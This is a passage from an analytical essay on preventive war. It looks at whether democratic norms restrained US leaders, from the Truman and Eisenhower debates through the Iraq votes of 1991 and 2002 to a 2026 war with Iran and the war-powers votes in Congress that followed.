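Even if leaders did have these fears, they are not peculiar to democracies. *Haunted by the Preventive War Paradox* (Silverstone 2016) describes how Bismarck reasoned in much the same way. By 1875 France was recovering quickly from its defeat four years earlier. Helmuth von Moltke, chief of the German general staff, calculated that France would be ready for a war of revenge by 1877, and that Germany would lose another 100,000 soldiers if it waited until then. Bismarck did not dispute these estimates, but he thought a war fought only to keep France weak would persuade Britain, Russia and Austria to combine against Germany. Rumours of such a war were enough for the British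 prime minister, Benjamin Disraeli, to explore an alliance with Russia.

In November 1887 Moltke and his deputy proposed attacking Russia that winter, and Bismarck refused again. He answered to an emperor and had started or welcomed three wars between 1864 and 1870, so neither voters nor a dislike of war explains his caution. Similar doubts in London in 1936 are therefore weak evidence that democracy held Britain back.

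### American proposals to attack the Soviet Union

The United States was in a stronger position after 1945 than Britain had been in 1936, and Silverstone collects proposals from Americans who wanted to use that advantage. Within months of the Japanese surrender, the Joint Intelligence Committee, which advised the military chiefs, recommended an atomic strike if Soviet industry and science advanced enough to support an eventual attack on the United States or a defence against an American one. General Leslie Groves, who had run the wartime bomb project, wrote in 1946 that a "ruthlessly realistic" America would destroy any unfriendly country's capacity to make atomic weapons before it became a threat.

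Some writers made a moral case for attacking. The anti-communist author James Burnham argued that if war was coming anyway, and an early blow would save lives, striking first was an obligation. The philosopher Bertrand Russell, later a famous campaigner against the bomb, believed that war between great powers was inevitable and would be far less destructive if fought while only one side had nuclear weapons. Moral reasoning could therefore support either war or peace, depending on whether a writer expected a worse war later.

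Until 1949 the United States did not have the means to fight a preventive war against the Soviet Union. In April 1947 the chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission told President Truman that no atomic bombs were ready for immediate use, and that July the country had 13. During the Soviet blockade of Berlin in 1948, the secretary of defence and the air force chief of staff recommended that Truman consider a plan for dropping about 100. The country had 50, and 32 bombers to carry them. Planners expected the full attack to cause seven million casualties among Soviet citizens, but could not promise that it would stop the Soviet army from advancing into western Europe.

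Silverstone concludes that moral limits were never really tested in these years. But he also notes that Truman put a good deal of effort into a scheme for international control of atomic weapons, including America's own, and never ordered a crash programme to make a preventive attack possible. If only a shortage of bombs had held Truman back, he might have built them faster. However, he also believed that the American lead would last for years, so he may have seen no reason to hurry.

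### Truman and NSC-68

After the Soviet Union tested an atomic bomb in August 1949 and North Korea invaded the South the following June, officials could not ignore the subject of preventive war. Marc Trachtenberg's *A Wasting Asset* (1988) argued that thinking about preventive war was surprisingly common in Washington in the decade after 1945, particularly in the air force. The historian's evidence is hard to reconcile with Hans Morgenthau's 1948 claim that Americans refused to consider the possibility seriously. Trachtenberg still thought that moral opposition, as well as strategic difficulty, helped explain why the United States never attacked the Soviet Union.

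NSC-68, the strategy paper that officials wrote for Truman in April 1950, contains the fullest rejection of preventive war. It described the Soviet threat in alarming terms and expected the Soviet arsenal to grow from between 10 and 20 bombs in mid-1950 to 200 by mid-1954, when the Soviet Union might be able to deliver 100 on American targets. It nevertheless ruled out a surprise attack, for two separate reasons. First, it estimated that atomic bombing alone would not make the Soviet government surrender, and that Soviet armies could still overrun most of Europe and Asia. Second, the attack would be "repugnant to many Americans". NSC-68 predicted that the public would probably rally at first, but that responsibility for striking first would be "morally corrosive" and many people would doubt that the government had honestly tried to find a peaceful settlement.

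The moral objection to preventive war in NSC-68 is largely a forecast of how the domestic audience would react. In the model's terms, its drafters expected k to be low in the first weeks and to rise afterwards. They did not object to preemption, and wanted the United States to strike first, if it could, when a Soviet attack was on its way. This is close to Levy's distinction between prevention and preemption, and suggests that they had thought about exactly what they were ruling out.

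That summer several officials supported the idea anyway. The defence secretary, Louis Johnson, favoured preventive war only in private, but Francis Matthews, the navy secretary, argued for it in a speech in Boston on 25 August 1950. A few days later Major General Orvil Anderson, who ran the Air War College, told a reporter that he could break up Russia's atomic bases in a week if ordered to. Anderson lost his command, and Truman told the country that preventive war was "the weapon of dictators, not of free democratic countries like the United States". Matthews, a civilian, stayed in his post for nearly another year.

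This is the clearest statement of the norm by any president, but Truman had other reasons for making it. American troops were fighting in Korea, he did not want the Soviet Union to join in, and his European allies would have been the first victims of a wider war. He would have needed to disown Matthews and Anderson whatever he thought about the ethics. In a private note of January 1952, frustrated with the Korean armistice talks, he sketched an ultimatum threatening to destroy Soviet and Chinese cities, but he never sent it. The note doesn't show that he wanted a preventive war, but his private thoughts about starting one were less consistent than his speeches.

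Public opinion matched the speeches. In July 1950, 79 per cent of Americans told Gallup that the country should not declare war on Russia, and 15 per cent said it should. In August 1954, 76 per cent rejected going to war while the United States still had the advantage in atomic and hydrogen bombs, and 13 per cent agreed. Silverstone infers that Americans never gave up hope that war was avoidable. That fits badly with another poll he cites, from October 1954, in which 64 per cent thought a major war with Russia was bound to come sooner or later. Most people seem to have expected war but not wanted to start it. Gallup did not ask why, so the answers could reflect conscience, fear of the bombs, or a wish to put the war off.

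### Eisenhower considers it

Dwight Eisenhower took preventive war more seriously than Truman did in public. In August 1953 the Soviet Union tested a thermonuclear device, and the secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, was arguing for a "spectacular effort" to reduce tensions. Dulles thought that no democracy could demand as much of its people in an arms race as a dictatorship could, and that trying would bankrupt the United States. Eisenhower agreed about the danger and wrote in a memorandum to Dulles on 8 September that an endless race would drive the country either to war or to some form of dictatorial government. In that case, he wrote, Americans would have to consider whether their duty to future generations required them to start the war at the best moment they could choose.

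This passage fits oddly with Schweller's theory. The president feared that democracy might not survive a long arms race, and he treated this as a reason to consider preventive war, whereas the usual argument is that democratic values rule such a war out.

Eisenhower discussed preventive war against the Soviet Union more than once. Churchill recalled suggesting to him that if the West really believed the Russians meant to destroy it, perhaps it should act before they caught up in atomic bombs. By Churchill's account, Eisenhower replied that "it ought to be considered". At a National Security Council meeting in June 1954, Eisenhower asked whether the United States should now get ready to fight the Soviet Union, and said he had raised this before and had never been joking. In the same year, a study group working for the Joint Chiefs of Staff proposed that the government consider deliberately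 starting a war before Soviet hydrogen bombs became a serious danger. The army chief of staff, Matthew Ridgway, objected that this violated the country's founding principles.

By the end of 1954 Eisenhower had decided against preventive war with the Soviet Union. NSC 5440, the policy paper he approved that December, committed the United States and its allies to reject preventive war and any acts intended to provoke war. Silverstone attributes his decision to three reasons rather than to a belief that such a war was illegitimate. The United States could no longer prevent a Soviet nuclear reply that would kill millions of Americans. Eisenhower could not see what anyone would do with the world after winning. And Congress could not debate and vote on a declaration of war in secret, so the attack would not be a surprise, a reason George Kennan also gave.

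At a press conference in August 1954, Eisenhower called preventive war impossible because it would leave several cities in ruins. Asked whether his reasons were only military, he said there were also moral and political ones, but that the idea was so unthinkable under modern conditions that he saw no use in going further. He thought the practical case was enough. Dulles objected on moral grounds, writing that no man should claim the power to decide that mankind would benefit from killing tens of millions of people.

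### Telling a moral bar from a high price

A government may reject preventive war because it thinks attacking would be wrong or because it thinks the losses and risks would be too great, and its behavior should differ depending on the reason. If losses and risks are the reason, its interest in attacking should grow as the odds of success improve and fade once the target can retaliate, and officials should ask for the forces that would make an attack feasible. If the objection is moral, leaders should refuse even when their staff report good odds, and should give the moral reason in private to colleagues who would have accepted a practical one.

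Eisenhower's record mostly fits the view that leaders hold back when they expect war to bring heavy losses. The American stockpile grew from about 300 bombs in 1950 to more than 1,000 in 1953, when the Soviet Union had perhaps 120. Eisenhower repeatedly raised the question of preventive war while the lead was large and dropped it when he concluded that retaliation would be devastating. Truman's record is harder to explain this way, because he had most of the same advantage in 1952 but there is no record of him weighing a preventive attack with his advisers as Eisenhower did. Both the president and the odds changed, so we cannot tell from these cases how much each mattered. British leaders in the 1930s also seem to have been responding to the expected losses, since they tried to improve their odds by rearming.

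When a war would badly damage the attacker, a leader's restraint also doesn't show whether moral objections mattered. Suppose the United States had a 0.95 chance of winning a war immediately and would have only a 0.1 chance later. With F at 1 and the other side's cost at 0.1, as before, a leader attacks only if cA and k add up to less than 0.7. Once the expected damage to America exceeds 0.7, the leader does not attack whatever the value of k, so restraint provides no information about it. If the damage were only 0.3, restraint would mean that k was at least 0.4, which would be good evidence of a powerful domestic constraint. The years that could provide such evidence are roughly 1950 to 1953, when the American arsenal was large and the Soviet Union's ability to retaliate was still limited. Even then, the Soviet army could have occupied much of western Europe, and much of the American army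 was in Korea.

The documents show that the norm against preventive war affected what officials could say. Johnson kept his view private, Anderson lost his command, and the government formally disowned preventive war in 1950 and 1954. The documents also contain sincere moral objections, such as those of Dulles and Ridgway, that were not obviously meant to please anyone. But they record no case in which a president heard that the war could be won with tolerable losses and refused on principle. Some historians claim more than this evidence supports. George Quester's *Nuclear Monopoly* (2000) credits American democratic norms with the decision not to attack, while most other studies that Silverstone reviews give weight to both norms and strategy.

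Silverstone considers the early Cold War an unfair test, because the only preventive war available was an unprovoked nuclear attack that would have killed vast numbers of civilians.

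## Whether voters and legislators reject preventive war on principle

Silverstone points out that Iraq is a fairer test of the moral objection because an American attack there needed no nuclear weapons and risked far less damage in return. The United States went to war with Iraq in 1991 and 2003. Both times, the government cited Iraq's nuclear ambitions and Congress voted on whether to authorize force.

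### The Iraqi bomb in 1990 and 1991

In November 1990, three months after Iraq seized Kuwait, President George H. W. Bush was preparing to drive Iraqi forces out and having some trouble explaining why the war would be worth American lives. A New York Times and CBS News poll that month asked which aims would justify military action. Fifty-four per cent said that stopping Saddam Hussein from developing nuclear weapons was a good enough reason, while only about a third said the same of restoring Kuwait's government or protecting oil supplies. Later that month Bush told American troops in Saudi Arabia that anyone who thought Iraq was years away from an atomic weapon might be seriously underestimating the threat.

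The preventive reason for war was therefore more popular than the reason international law recognised, which is some evidence against the view that citizens find prevention repugnant. But respondents were not judging a purely preventive war, because Iraq had already conquered a neighbour. People who would not have supported an attack over nuclear weapons alone may have accepted them as a reason for war once Iraq had committed aggression.

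Support also varied with UN approval and expected casualties. It stayed around 37 per cent until the UN Security Council approved force at the end of November, and later polls consistently found majorities in favour. In a Washington Post poll just before the fighting began, 60 per cent supported war. That fell to 52 per cent if 1,000 American troops would die and to 37 per cent if 10,000 would.

Congress authorised the war in January 1991 by 250 votes to 183 in the House and only 52 to 47 in the Senate.

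### What members of Congress said in 2002

In October 2002 Congress authorised President George W. Bush to attack Iraq, by 296 votes to 133 in the House and 77 to 23 in the Senate. He got 25 more Senate votes for a war against a predicted threat than his father got in 1991 for driving Iraq out of Kuwait, the opposite of what a norm against preventive war should produce. Other factors could explain the larger vote, including a weaker Iraqi army, the memory of the easy victory in 1991 and, above all, the terrorist attacks of September 2001.

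Silverstone read the complete transcripts of the 2002 congressional debates and recorded which of eleven reasons each speaker gave. The evidence is unusually good because 95 per cent of senators and 84 per cent of the representatives who voted explained their positions.

In the House, 70 per cent of the resolution's opponents rejected preventive war on principle, while 31 per cent said that the war would cost too much when no attack was imminent. Jim Leach, an Iowa Republican, gave one of the fullest statements of the principle. He wanted to keep the standard that Secretary of State Daniel Webster set out in 1842, which required a need for self-defence that left no moment for deliberation. Senators who voted no put more weight on practical costs, which 20 of the 23 mentioned.

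Twenty-two senators spoke against preventive war in principle, and nine of them voted for the resolution anyway. Dick Armey, the Republican majority leader in the House, had said that an unprovoked attack would not be consistent with what America had been or should be, but he also voted yes after an emotional speech.

Senator Richard Durbin proposed an amendment that would have allowed preemptive but not preventive war, by authorizing force against an "imminent threat" from Iraq instead of a "continuing threat". Thirty senators supported it, and eight of them then voted for the original resolution. Nine senators who voted for the resolution had spoken against preventive war. Allowing for overlap between these groups, 14 senators voted for a kind of war they had objected to. Had all 14 voted no, the resolution would still have passed by 63 to 37, and its opponents would have been four short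 of the 41 needed to sustain a filibuster.

The supporters mostly talked about terrorism. In the House, 71 per cent of them cited the September 2001 attacks or the danger that Iraq would arm terrorists, as did 68 per cent in the Senate. Only 23 per cent of the Senate supporters who spoke treated Iraq's weapons alone as a sufficient reason. Even in Congress, then, the argument that a rival was getting stronger persuaded relatively few people until someone connected it to a past attack.

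Speeches are imperfect evidence of motive. A representative who expected the war to go badly, or who disliked the president, might have found it more dignified to talk about principle. Ideology predicted the votes well. Using ratings from Americans for Democratic Action, a liberal pressure group, Silverstone found that 98 per cent of conservative representatives supported the resolution while 71 per cent of liberals opposed it. If democratic citizens shared a principled opposition to preventive war, it should not have been so rare among conservatives. Liberals did not reliably oppose the resolution either, since liberal senators supported it by 21 to 19.

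### What the public accepted

In the summer of 2002 the Pew Research Center asked Americans to choose between deterring hostile states and attacking them first. Respondents preferred deterrence by 66 per cent to 25, with majorities in both parties. Yet support for using force to remove Saddam Hussein never fell below 50 per cent between November 2001 and January 2003. Answers varied widely in January 2003 when Pew attached conditions to the question.

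| Condition in the question | Support for force |
|---|---|
| None | 68 per cent |
| Inspectors find that Iraq is hiding banned weapons | 76 per cent |
| Inspectors find that Iraq is hiding the ability to make them easily | 46 per cent |
| Inspectors find no weapons but cannot be sure there are none | 28 per cent |
| The United States suffers thousands of casualties | 43 per cent |
| Allies do not support the war | 26 per cent |

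The answers about inspections bear most directly on preventive war. Support was 30 points lower if inspectors found only the ability to make banned weapons, rather than the weapons themselves, and another 18 points lower if they found nothing. Voters seem to have been judging how good the government's forecast was. That fits the worked example, in which people who doubted the forecast thought the war was a mistake even though they shared the leader's aims.

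The effects of casualties and allies are harder to interpret. Voters dislike losses in any war, as the 1991 poll shows. Allies might matter because they make a war seem legitimate or because they share the burden, but Silverstone notes that no pollster had asked which.

When Pew asked opponents of the war to explain their view in their own words, 24 per cent mentioned casualties, 10 per cent said the government had not proved its case, and 9 per cent said that Iraq had not hurt the United States or that nothing justified striking first. Only the last group stated the norm against preventive war. More opponents may have held it without mentioning it, but it was evidently not what most of them thought of first.

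Supporters and opponents of the Iraq war differed much more in their beliefs about the September 2001 attacks than in their beliefs about Iraqi nuclear weapons. Among supporters, 86 per cent thought Iraq had nuclear weapons or was close to having them, as did 70 per cent of opponents. But 79 per cent of supporters thought Saddam had helped the attackers and 13 per cent thought he had not, while opponents were almost evenly split.

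Saddam Hussein had not helped the September 11 hijackers, but many Americans believed he had, which complicates Silverstone's conclusion that fear of terrorism overrode any resistance to preventive war. For those who believed it, the invasion was partly retaliation, so they could support it and still oppose preventive war. Some had probably decided to support the war first and adopted the belief afterwards, so the polls cannot show how many would have changed their minds if they had known the truth. But the number who knowingly supported an unprovoked war must have been a good deal smaller than the headline figures suggest. The polls fit Hans Morgenthau's claim that Americans need war to come as another nation's evil deed rather better than they fit the claim that Americans will not fight preventive wars.

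Silverstone commissioned a national survey in November 2003, when American forces had occupied Iraq for seven months without finding weapons of mass destruction. The Carnegie Council reports that 76 per cent agreed that the United States should not attack countries that pose no imminent threat, and 18 per cent disagreed. However, 50 per cent supported force against a country developing chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, even if nobody expected it to threaten the United States directly, and 43 per cent opposed it. Respondents favoured force against Iran by 47 per cent to 43 if it was suspected of developing nuclear weapons.

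If the same people answered all these questions, at least 26 per cent of them endorsed the rule and then made an exception to it in the same interview. They were not necessarily confused, since many people who agree that lying is wrong can think of lies they would tell. But a rule that people set aside whenever someone mentions nuclear weapons offers little protection against preventive war, because governments nearly always propose such wars over nuclear weapons.

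Republicans and conservatives supported force by very large margins on every question, and Democrats and liberals opposed it by equally large margins. Some of that must have been loyalty or hostility to a Republican president, which a survey taken under one president cannot separate from conviction.

### Experiments on striking a nuclear programme

Survey experiments avoid part of this problem by describing an invented country and changing one detail at random, so that any difference between the groups' answers comes from that detail. In the best-known one, *Public Opinion and the Democratic Peace* (2013), Tomz and Weeks asked Americans and Britons whether to bomb the nuclear sites of a country that would have its first nuclear bomb within six months. Such an attack would be a preventive strike. They described the country as a democracy to some respondents and as a non-democracy to others.

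Bell and Quek (2018), in *Authoritarian Public Opinion and the Democratic Peace*, put nearly the same scenario to people in China. In their version the country's motives "remain unclear", it has refused every request to stop, and its conventional forces are half as strong as China's.

| Respondents | Support for striking a non-democracy | Support for striking a democracy |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 53 per cent | 42 per cent |
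| Britain | 34 per cent | 21 per cent |
| China | 39 per cent | 33 per cent |

In a hypothetical scenario, about half of Americans would support bombing a non-democracy that had attacked nobody. That is hard to reconcile with a widespread belief that such attacks are wrong, though the scenario involves an air strike on a weaker country and the result might not apply to an invasion. Britons were much less willing to support the strike, although they also live in a democracy.

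Tomz and Weeks found that people saw a democratic target as less threatening and attacking it as more immoral, while their expectations of cost and success changed little. Moral judgement therefore influences support for preventive strikes, but much of it depends on who the target is. Schweller expects democracies to accommodate a rising democracy and resist a rising autocracy, and these attitudes would help explain that behaviour.

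The Chinese figures matter more for the argument about regime type because China is an autocracy. Respondents there were less willing to strike than Americans and only a little more willing than Britons. Like both groups, they were more reluctant to strike a democracy. They were about as reluctant to strike an ally, but trade with the target made almost no difference. If an autocracy's citizens have much the same scruples as a democracy's, those scruples cannot explain why the two kinds of government behave differently. The difference would have to arise because elected leaders have more reason to heed them.

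Small differences between countries deserve little weight, because Chinese respondents may be careful about what they tell a pollster and the options offered also affect the answers. Bell and Quek let people say that they neither favoured nor opposed the strike. In a 2013 online survey in China, people read about an unnamed country that was almost certain to win and could answer only that it should or should not attack. At least half said it should. United Nations approval influenced their answers more than the target's form of government did.

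Chinese opinion also responds to the likely consequences of a war. *Russian Invasion of Ukraine and Chinese Public Support for War* reports that Russia's attack modestly increased Chinese support for using force, and that information about Western military countermeasures reduced it. This information made respondents less willing to support an invasion of Taiwan but had a negligible effect on support for military coercion short of invasion. Information about Western economic sanctions barely offset the effect of Russia's invasion.

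None of these experiments varies how far off the target's attack is, which is the feature that defines preventive war. To measure the norm directly, researchers would need to keep the target and the expected losses the same and tell some people that the target's attack was years away, others that it was imminent, and others that it had already happened. Few experiments do this, and most recent work bears on the question only indirectly. Horschig (2021) used survey experiments in Israel and the United States to study support for a preemptive nuclear strike, and argued that people are more likely to endorse one when reminded of their own death. That might partly explain why support for attacking Iraq was so high in the year after September 2001, when such reminders were common.

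*A Matter of Principle* (Dill, Myers and Schubiger 2026) disputes the usual view that Americans are prudent about war rather than principled, and support interventions that are likely to succeed with few losses. Its experiment tested whether Americans care if a country's people consent to the intervention. Few populations will ask for foreign air strikes on their nuclear plants, but leaders can claim consent for a larger war. In March 2003 Vice President Dick Cheney predicted that Iraqis would greet American troops as liberators.

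Public opinion can also sway officials. Peace Research Center Prague's *Does public opinion shape elite preferences on nuclear weapon use?* (2025) describes an experiment on members of the British parliament and on British and American government employees. Public support made them significantly more willing to endorse using nuclear weapons first against a country that had none. If public support can weaken even the view that nuclear weapons are different, a principle against preventive war held only by officials would probably not last long once the public wanted such a war.

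### Why opposition parties support or resist a war

Most voters know little about a foreign rival and take their cue from politicians, so it matters why an opposition party supports or opposes a war plan. Kenneth Schultz, a political scientist, assumes that opposition parties want office and can't stop the government. They therefore support wars they expect to go well, to share the credit, and oppose wars they expect to go badly, to benefit from public anger later. On that view, a foreign enemy can infer from a divided parliament that the government expects trouble and may be bluffing.

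Levy and Mabe, in *Politically Motivated Opposition to War* (2004), think a party sometimes opposes a war because it expects the war to be popular. A victory might strengthen the government for years, or add territory full of its supporters. A party might also oppose a war that most of the country wants because its own base dislikes it. In 1798 President John Adams and the Federalists pushed for war with France, and the Jeffersonian Republicans resisted because they expected a popular war that the Federalists would use to suppress dissent. Adams drafted a declaration of war but never sent it to Congress because he feared it would fail. By 1812 the Republicans were in power and wanted war with Britain. The Federalists resisted, partly because settlers in a conquered Canada or Florida would probably have voted Republican.

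Both parties had switched sides on war when they switched places in government. Levy and Mabe suggest such comparisons as a way to tell partisan motives from principled ones. A party's statements alone do not reveal its motives. Many Whigs called the war with Mexico in the 1840s immoral and unjust, and some sincerely believed it, but the party also feared that new slave territory would split it before the 1848 election.

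An opposition party that votes against a popular war takes a risk, because the war may happen anyway. Suppose that, on some scale of political fortune, the party loses 0.2 if it votes in favour, 0.5 if it votes against and the war happens, and nothing if it blocks the war. Voting against is then better only if the chance of blocking the war is above 60 per cent, because a 40 per cent chance of losing 0.5 is as bad as losing 0.2 for certain. In October 2002 Republicans controlled the House, polls showed support for war with Iraq and an election was a month away, so Democrats who cared only about their careers had little reason to resist.

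Twenty-nine Democratic senators voted for the 2002 resolution, compared with ten who voted for war with Iraq in 1991. Democrats who voted no in 1991 had seen that war end quickly and prove popular. Of the nine senators who condemned preventive war and then voted for the 2002 resolution, four later ran for president: John Kerry, Joe Biden, Hillary Clinton and Christopher Dodd. This doesn't prove that ambition decided their votes, since they also gave reasons, but Schultz's theory would predict this pattern. Representatives from safe liberal districts risked little by opposing the war, even if they could not stop it, which may be why opposition was more common in the House than in the Senate and more often based on principle.

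Oppositions can also make mistakes because governments mislead them. In 1982 Israel's Labour leaders gave qualified support to a limited operation in Lebanon and would almost certainly have refused if they had known the government planned to go on to Beirut. They kept quiet even after they found out, and voted almost unanimously against a motion of no confidence while the troops were fighting. Yitzhak Rabin had been against a large invasion from the start, but he came out against the war only in July, after public opinion had begun to turn.

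After 2003 many Democrats, and some Republicans, said they would not have supported the invasion had they known that Iraq lacked weapons of mass destruction. They were objecting to a bad forecast, because someone who rejects preventive war on principle would have opposed the invasion even if Iraq had had the weapons.

### A bar, a price or a preference

The polls and votes on Iraq show that American voters and legislators have no absolute objection to preventive war, at least against a weak opponent. Most Americans would still rather deter a rival than attack it, and they say so when the question is general enough. That preference gives way when a question mentions a dangerous weapon or a hated government, and it nearly disappeared when people connected the target to an attack on their own country.

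Voters' opposition to preventive war restrains a leader only if they are willing to act on it. In October 2004 the chief American weapons inspector reported that Iraq had no stockpiles of banned weapons, and the following month Bush won re-election. Two years later, with the occupation going badly and casualties mounting, his party lost both houses of Congress. Many things affect elections, but the order of events suggests that voters punished him more for the war's casualties and lack of success than for starting a preventive war. In the model, the political cost k would then come mostly from the chance of failure and only slightly from the norm against preventive war.

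Leaders can reduce some of the public's opposition to preventive war, but they have to collect evidence, win over allies and get a vote through the legislature, which takes time. The United States had debated war with Iraq for nearly 18 months before its forces were ready to attack. The delay hardly mattered because Iraq could do so little with it, but a rival nearly as strong as the attacker could use the same warning to make an attack too risky. The same public opposition can therefore be a minor obstacle to attacking a weak target and nearly rule out attacking a strong one.

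## The 2026 war with Iran as a test of democratic restraint

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. Unlike George W. Bush before the invasion of Iraq, President Donald Trump had not asked Congress for a vote, and polls taken soon after the attack found that more Americans opposed the war than supported it. The war is a good test of whether voters and legislators can stop an elected leader from starting a preventive war, though whether it counts depends partly on whether it was preventive.

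### From the 2025 strikes to the blockade

On 21 June 2025, while Israel and Iran were fighting, American air and naval forces struck Iranian nuclear facilities, according to the Congressional Research Service's *War Powers Issues* (2025). Trump claimed that the strikes had "obliterated" the nuclear programme, although American intelligence estimates contradicted this.

The attack of February 2026 was much larger. ABC News' *Iran live updates* (2026) recounts that the opening strikes killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, and many other officials and commanders. Iran retaliated across the region and largely closed the Strait of Hormuz, through which much of the world's oil passes. Trump ordered a ceasefire on 7 April, but the US Navy blockaded Iran's ports. In June the two governments signed a memorandum meant to end the war, and CBS News' *Trump says U.S. deal with Iran "is now complete"*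 (2026) reported that Trump had authorised the navy to lift the blockade.

By late June the United States and Iran were striking each other again. They agreed on 28 June to stop (The Straits Times, *Iran, US agree to halt attacks and renew talks*, 2026), but Trump declared the ceasefire over in July. On 23 July Al-Monitor (2026) reported a twelfth consecutive night of American strikes. In early December talks had stalled, the blockade was back, and the two sides were still exchanging strikes, though less intensely than in the spring.

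### Whether the war was preventive

The 2025 raid was a preventive strike like Israel's raid on Osirak. The 2026 attack was a war by any usual standard, since thousands of people had died in Iran by early May. It is harder to say whether the war was preventive, because the administration gave several reasons for it.

In July the White House said the president must be able to act decisively to ensure that Iran "never obtains a nuclear weapon", according to the Associated Press' *House again OKs resolution seeking to halt military action in Iran* (2026). This aim is preventive because Iran did not yet have a nuclear weapon. But the administration also claimed that Iran was an imminent threat, which would make the attack preemptive. Brookings' *The political consequences of the Iran war* (2026) reported that only 25 per cent of Americans believed this claim.

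The claim that an Iranian attack was imminent is hard to reconcile with Trump's own account of the 2025 strikes. If they had obliterated Iran's nuclear programme, as he said, Iran was hardly about to use a nuclear weapon eight months later. Iran could have been planning an attack with conventional missiles, but the administration had not made much of a case for that before the war. Five days before the attack, Elizabeth Saunders, a political scientist who studies how presidents decide on war, wrote in *Trump might start a war with Iran. Can anyone stop him?* (Good Authority, 2026) that Trump had said almost nothing about his goals or why they were urgent. But a president planning a surprise attack has a reason to keep quiet, so his silence doesn't prove that there was no imminent threat.

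Some supporters justified the war by pointing to what Iran had already done. Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, called it a "reckoning" for hundreds of Iranian attacks on Americans. Morgenthau expected democratic publics to need that kind of justification.

The case that the war was preventive is strongest if Trump and his advisers thought Iran was temporarily weak. The 2025 strikes had damaged the programme but, according to intelligence estimates, had not destroyed it. In the model's terms, p1 was high in February 2026 and p2 would fall as Iran rebuilt, so the attacker would lose something by waiting. But a government might also attack a weakened enemy simply for the chance to remove its leaders. Killing Khamenei fits that motive at least as well as a preventive one, and Trump's public aims seem to have included freedom for the Iranian people, since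 pollsters asked whether the war had achieved it.

Levy's problem with mixed motives therefore arises again. Under the looser test, the war was preventive if it would not have happened without the fear of a future Iranian bomb. That seems likely but will be hard to confirm until the records open. Israel's motive is easier to guess, since it had already bombed reactors in two other countries to stop them from building weapons. The rest of this section treats the war as at least partly preventive.

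### Public opinion before and after the attack

A few weeks before the war began, a survey cited by Brookings found that 70 per cent of voters thought presidents should get congressional approval before taking military action against another country. Polls soon after the attack averaged 48 per cent against the war and 43 per cent for it. *Iran War Is Souring Americans on the Middle East* (Katulis and Masthoff 2026) puts early opposition higher, at about six in ten, perhaps because it relied on polls with different questions.

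Support then fell. The main results, with their dates, were these.

| Pollster | When | Result |
|---|---|---|
| NBC News Decision Desk and SurveyMonkey | 30 March to 13 April | 67 per cent disapproved of Trump's handling of the war |
| Ipsos | April | 24 per cent thought the operation worthwhile and 51 per cent did not |
| Average of several polls | May | 38 per cent supported the war and 58 per cent disapproved |
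| Chicago Council on Global Affairs | Early May | 65 per cent thought the war had harmed national security and 86 per cent thought it had raised the cost of living or otherwise harmed it |
| Reuters and Ipsos | June | About one in four thought the war was worth its costs |

Presidents usually gain support when they send troops into danger, and Trump had recently seen this happen. American forces seized Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in January 2026. Saunders cites Economist/YouGov polling in which Republican support for using force to overthrow Maduro rose from 44 to 78 per cent after the operation. The share of Republicans who said Trump should ask Congress first fell from 58 to 21 per cent within days. Trump could have concluded from this that his own voters would approve once he had acted.

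The American public as a whole did not rally behind the war with Iran. The Venezuelan operation ended almost at once, while the Iran war closed a shipping route, pushed oil above $100 a barrel and helped to raise consumer prices by 3.8 per cent over the year. These economic effects explain the decline in support better than the opposition in the first days, when few people had yet felt them. The early opposition seems to have come more from doubt about the forecast of a threat, since three-quarters of Americans did not accept that it was imminent, and from objections that Trump had bypassed Congress, which 56 per cent said he should have consulted. By April, more than six in ten said he had no clear plan.

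That is fairly good evidence that voters are hard to convince without an attack to point to, but their doubts did not prevent this war.

### Congress votes after the fact

Before the war, Congress had given little sign that it would act. The Senate rejected a measure on Iran in June 2025 and, by a single vote, one on Venezuela in January 2026 (National Constitution Center, 2026). When Trump moved a large force to the Middle East in early 2026, neither chamber voted on whether he could use it. Members voted many times after the war began, almost always on proposals to make the president withdraw unless Congress authorised the fighting.

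| Date (2026) | Chamber | For limiting the war | Against | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 March | Senate | 47 | 53 | Failed |
| 5 March | House | 212 | 219 | Blocked |
| Mid-April | Senate | 47 | 52 | Failed |
| Mid-April | House | 213 | 214 | Failed |
| 14 May | House | 212 | 212 | Failed on a tie |
| 19 May | Senate | 50 | 47 | Advanced, but not a final vote |
| 3 June | House | 215 | 208 | Passed |
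| 16 June | Senate | 47 | 48 | Failed |
| 23 June | Senate | 50 | 48 | Passed the House's measure |
| 23 July | House | 214 | 208 | Passed |
| 23 July | Senate | 47 | 49 | Failed |
| 24 September | Senate | 49 | 50 | Failed |

*Congress Declines to Demand a Say in the Iran War* (Council on Foreign Relations, 2026) reports that the March votes followed party lines almost exactly. Todd Young, an Indiana Republican who had voted in January to limit operations in Venezuela, argued that restricting the president in the middle of a conflict would increase the danger. In April, during the ceasefire, the Maine Democrat Jared Golden opposed a similar measure because there were no hostilities to stop and it might weaken the American negotiating position. Once a president has attacked, legislators therefore have to consider how an open split would affect troops in combat or negotiators, as well as whether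 the war is a good idea.

The votes became closer as the war went on. Voteview (2026), a database of congressional votes, records the House tie in May. *Senate Fails To Advance Iran War Powers Resolution* (DeCamp, 2026) reports the Senate's procedural vote that month and its reversal on 16 June. Lawfare attributes the shift to the war's unpopularity, Trump's decision to continue it past a legal deadline, and the success of challengers he had backed against sitting Republicans. An incumbent who has already lost a primary has much less to fear from the president.

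On 23 June the Senate agreed to a measure that the House had passed three weeks earlier. U.S. Congress' *H. Con. Res. 86* (2026) directs the president to remove American forces from hostilities against Iran, except those needed to defend against imminent attack. The Office of Senator Jack Reed called it the first time since 1973 that both chambers had approved a concurrent resolution ordering a president to end a conflict. KSL's *Senate joins House in voting to halt Iran war, rebuking Trump* notes that two Republicans did not vote, and if both had voted no, the measure would have failed on a tie.

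The White House said the war powers resolution that Congress passed had "no significance" (ABC News, *Congress passes war powers resolution, offering rare rebuke of Trump*, 2026). A month later, American aircraft were bombing Iran every night. The House passed another resolution on 23 July by 214 to 208, with four Republicans in favour and 207 against (House Republican Cloakroom, *Summary of Business for Legislative Day of July 23, 2026*, 2026). The Senate rejected its own version the same day. Four Republican senators were absent, including Lisa Murkowski and Rand Paul, who had supported similar measures before (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). If those two had voted yes and the other two no, the Senate version would still have lost, 49 to 51.

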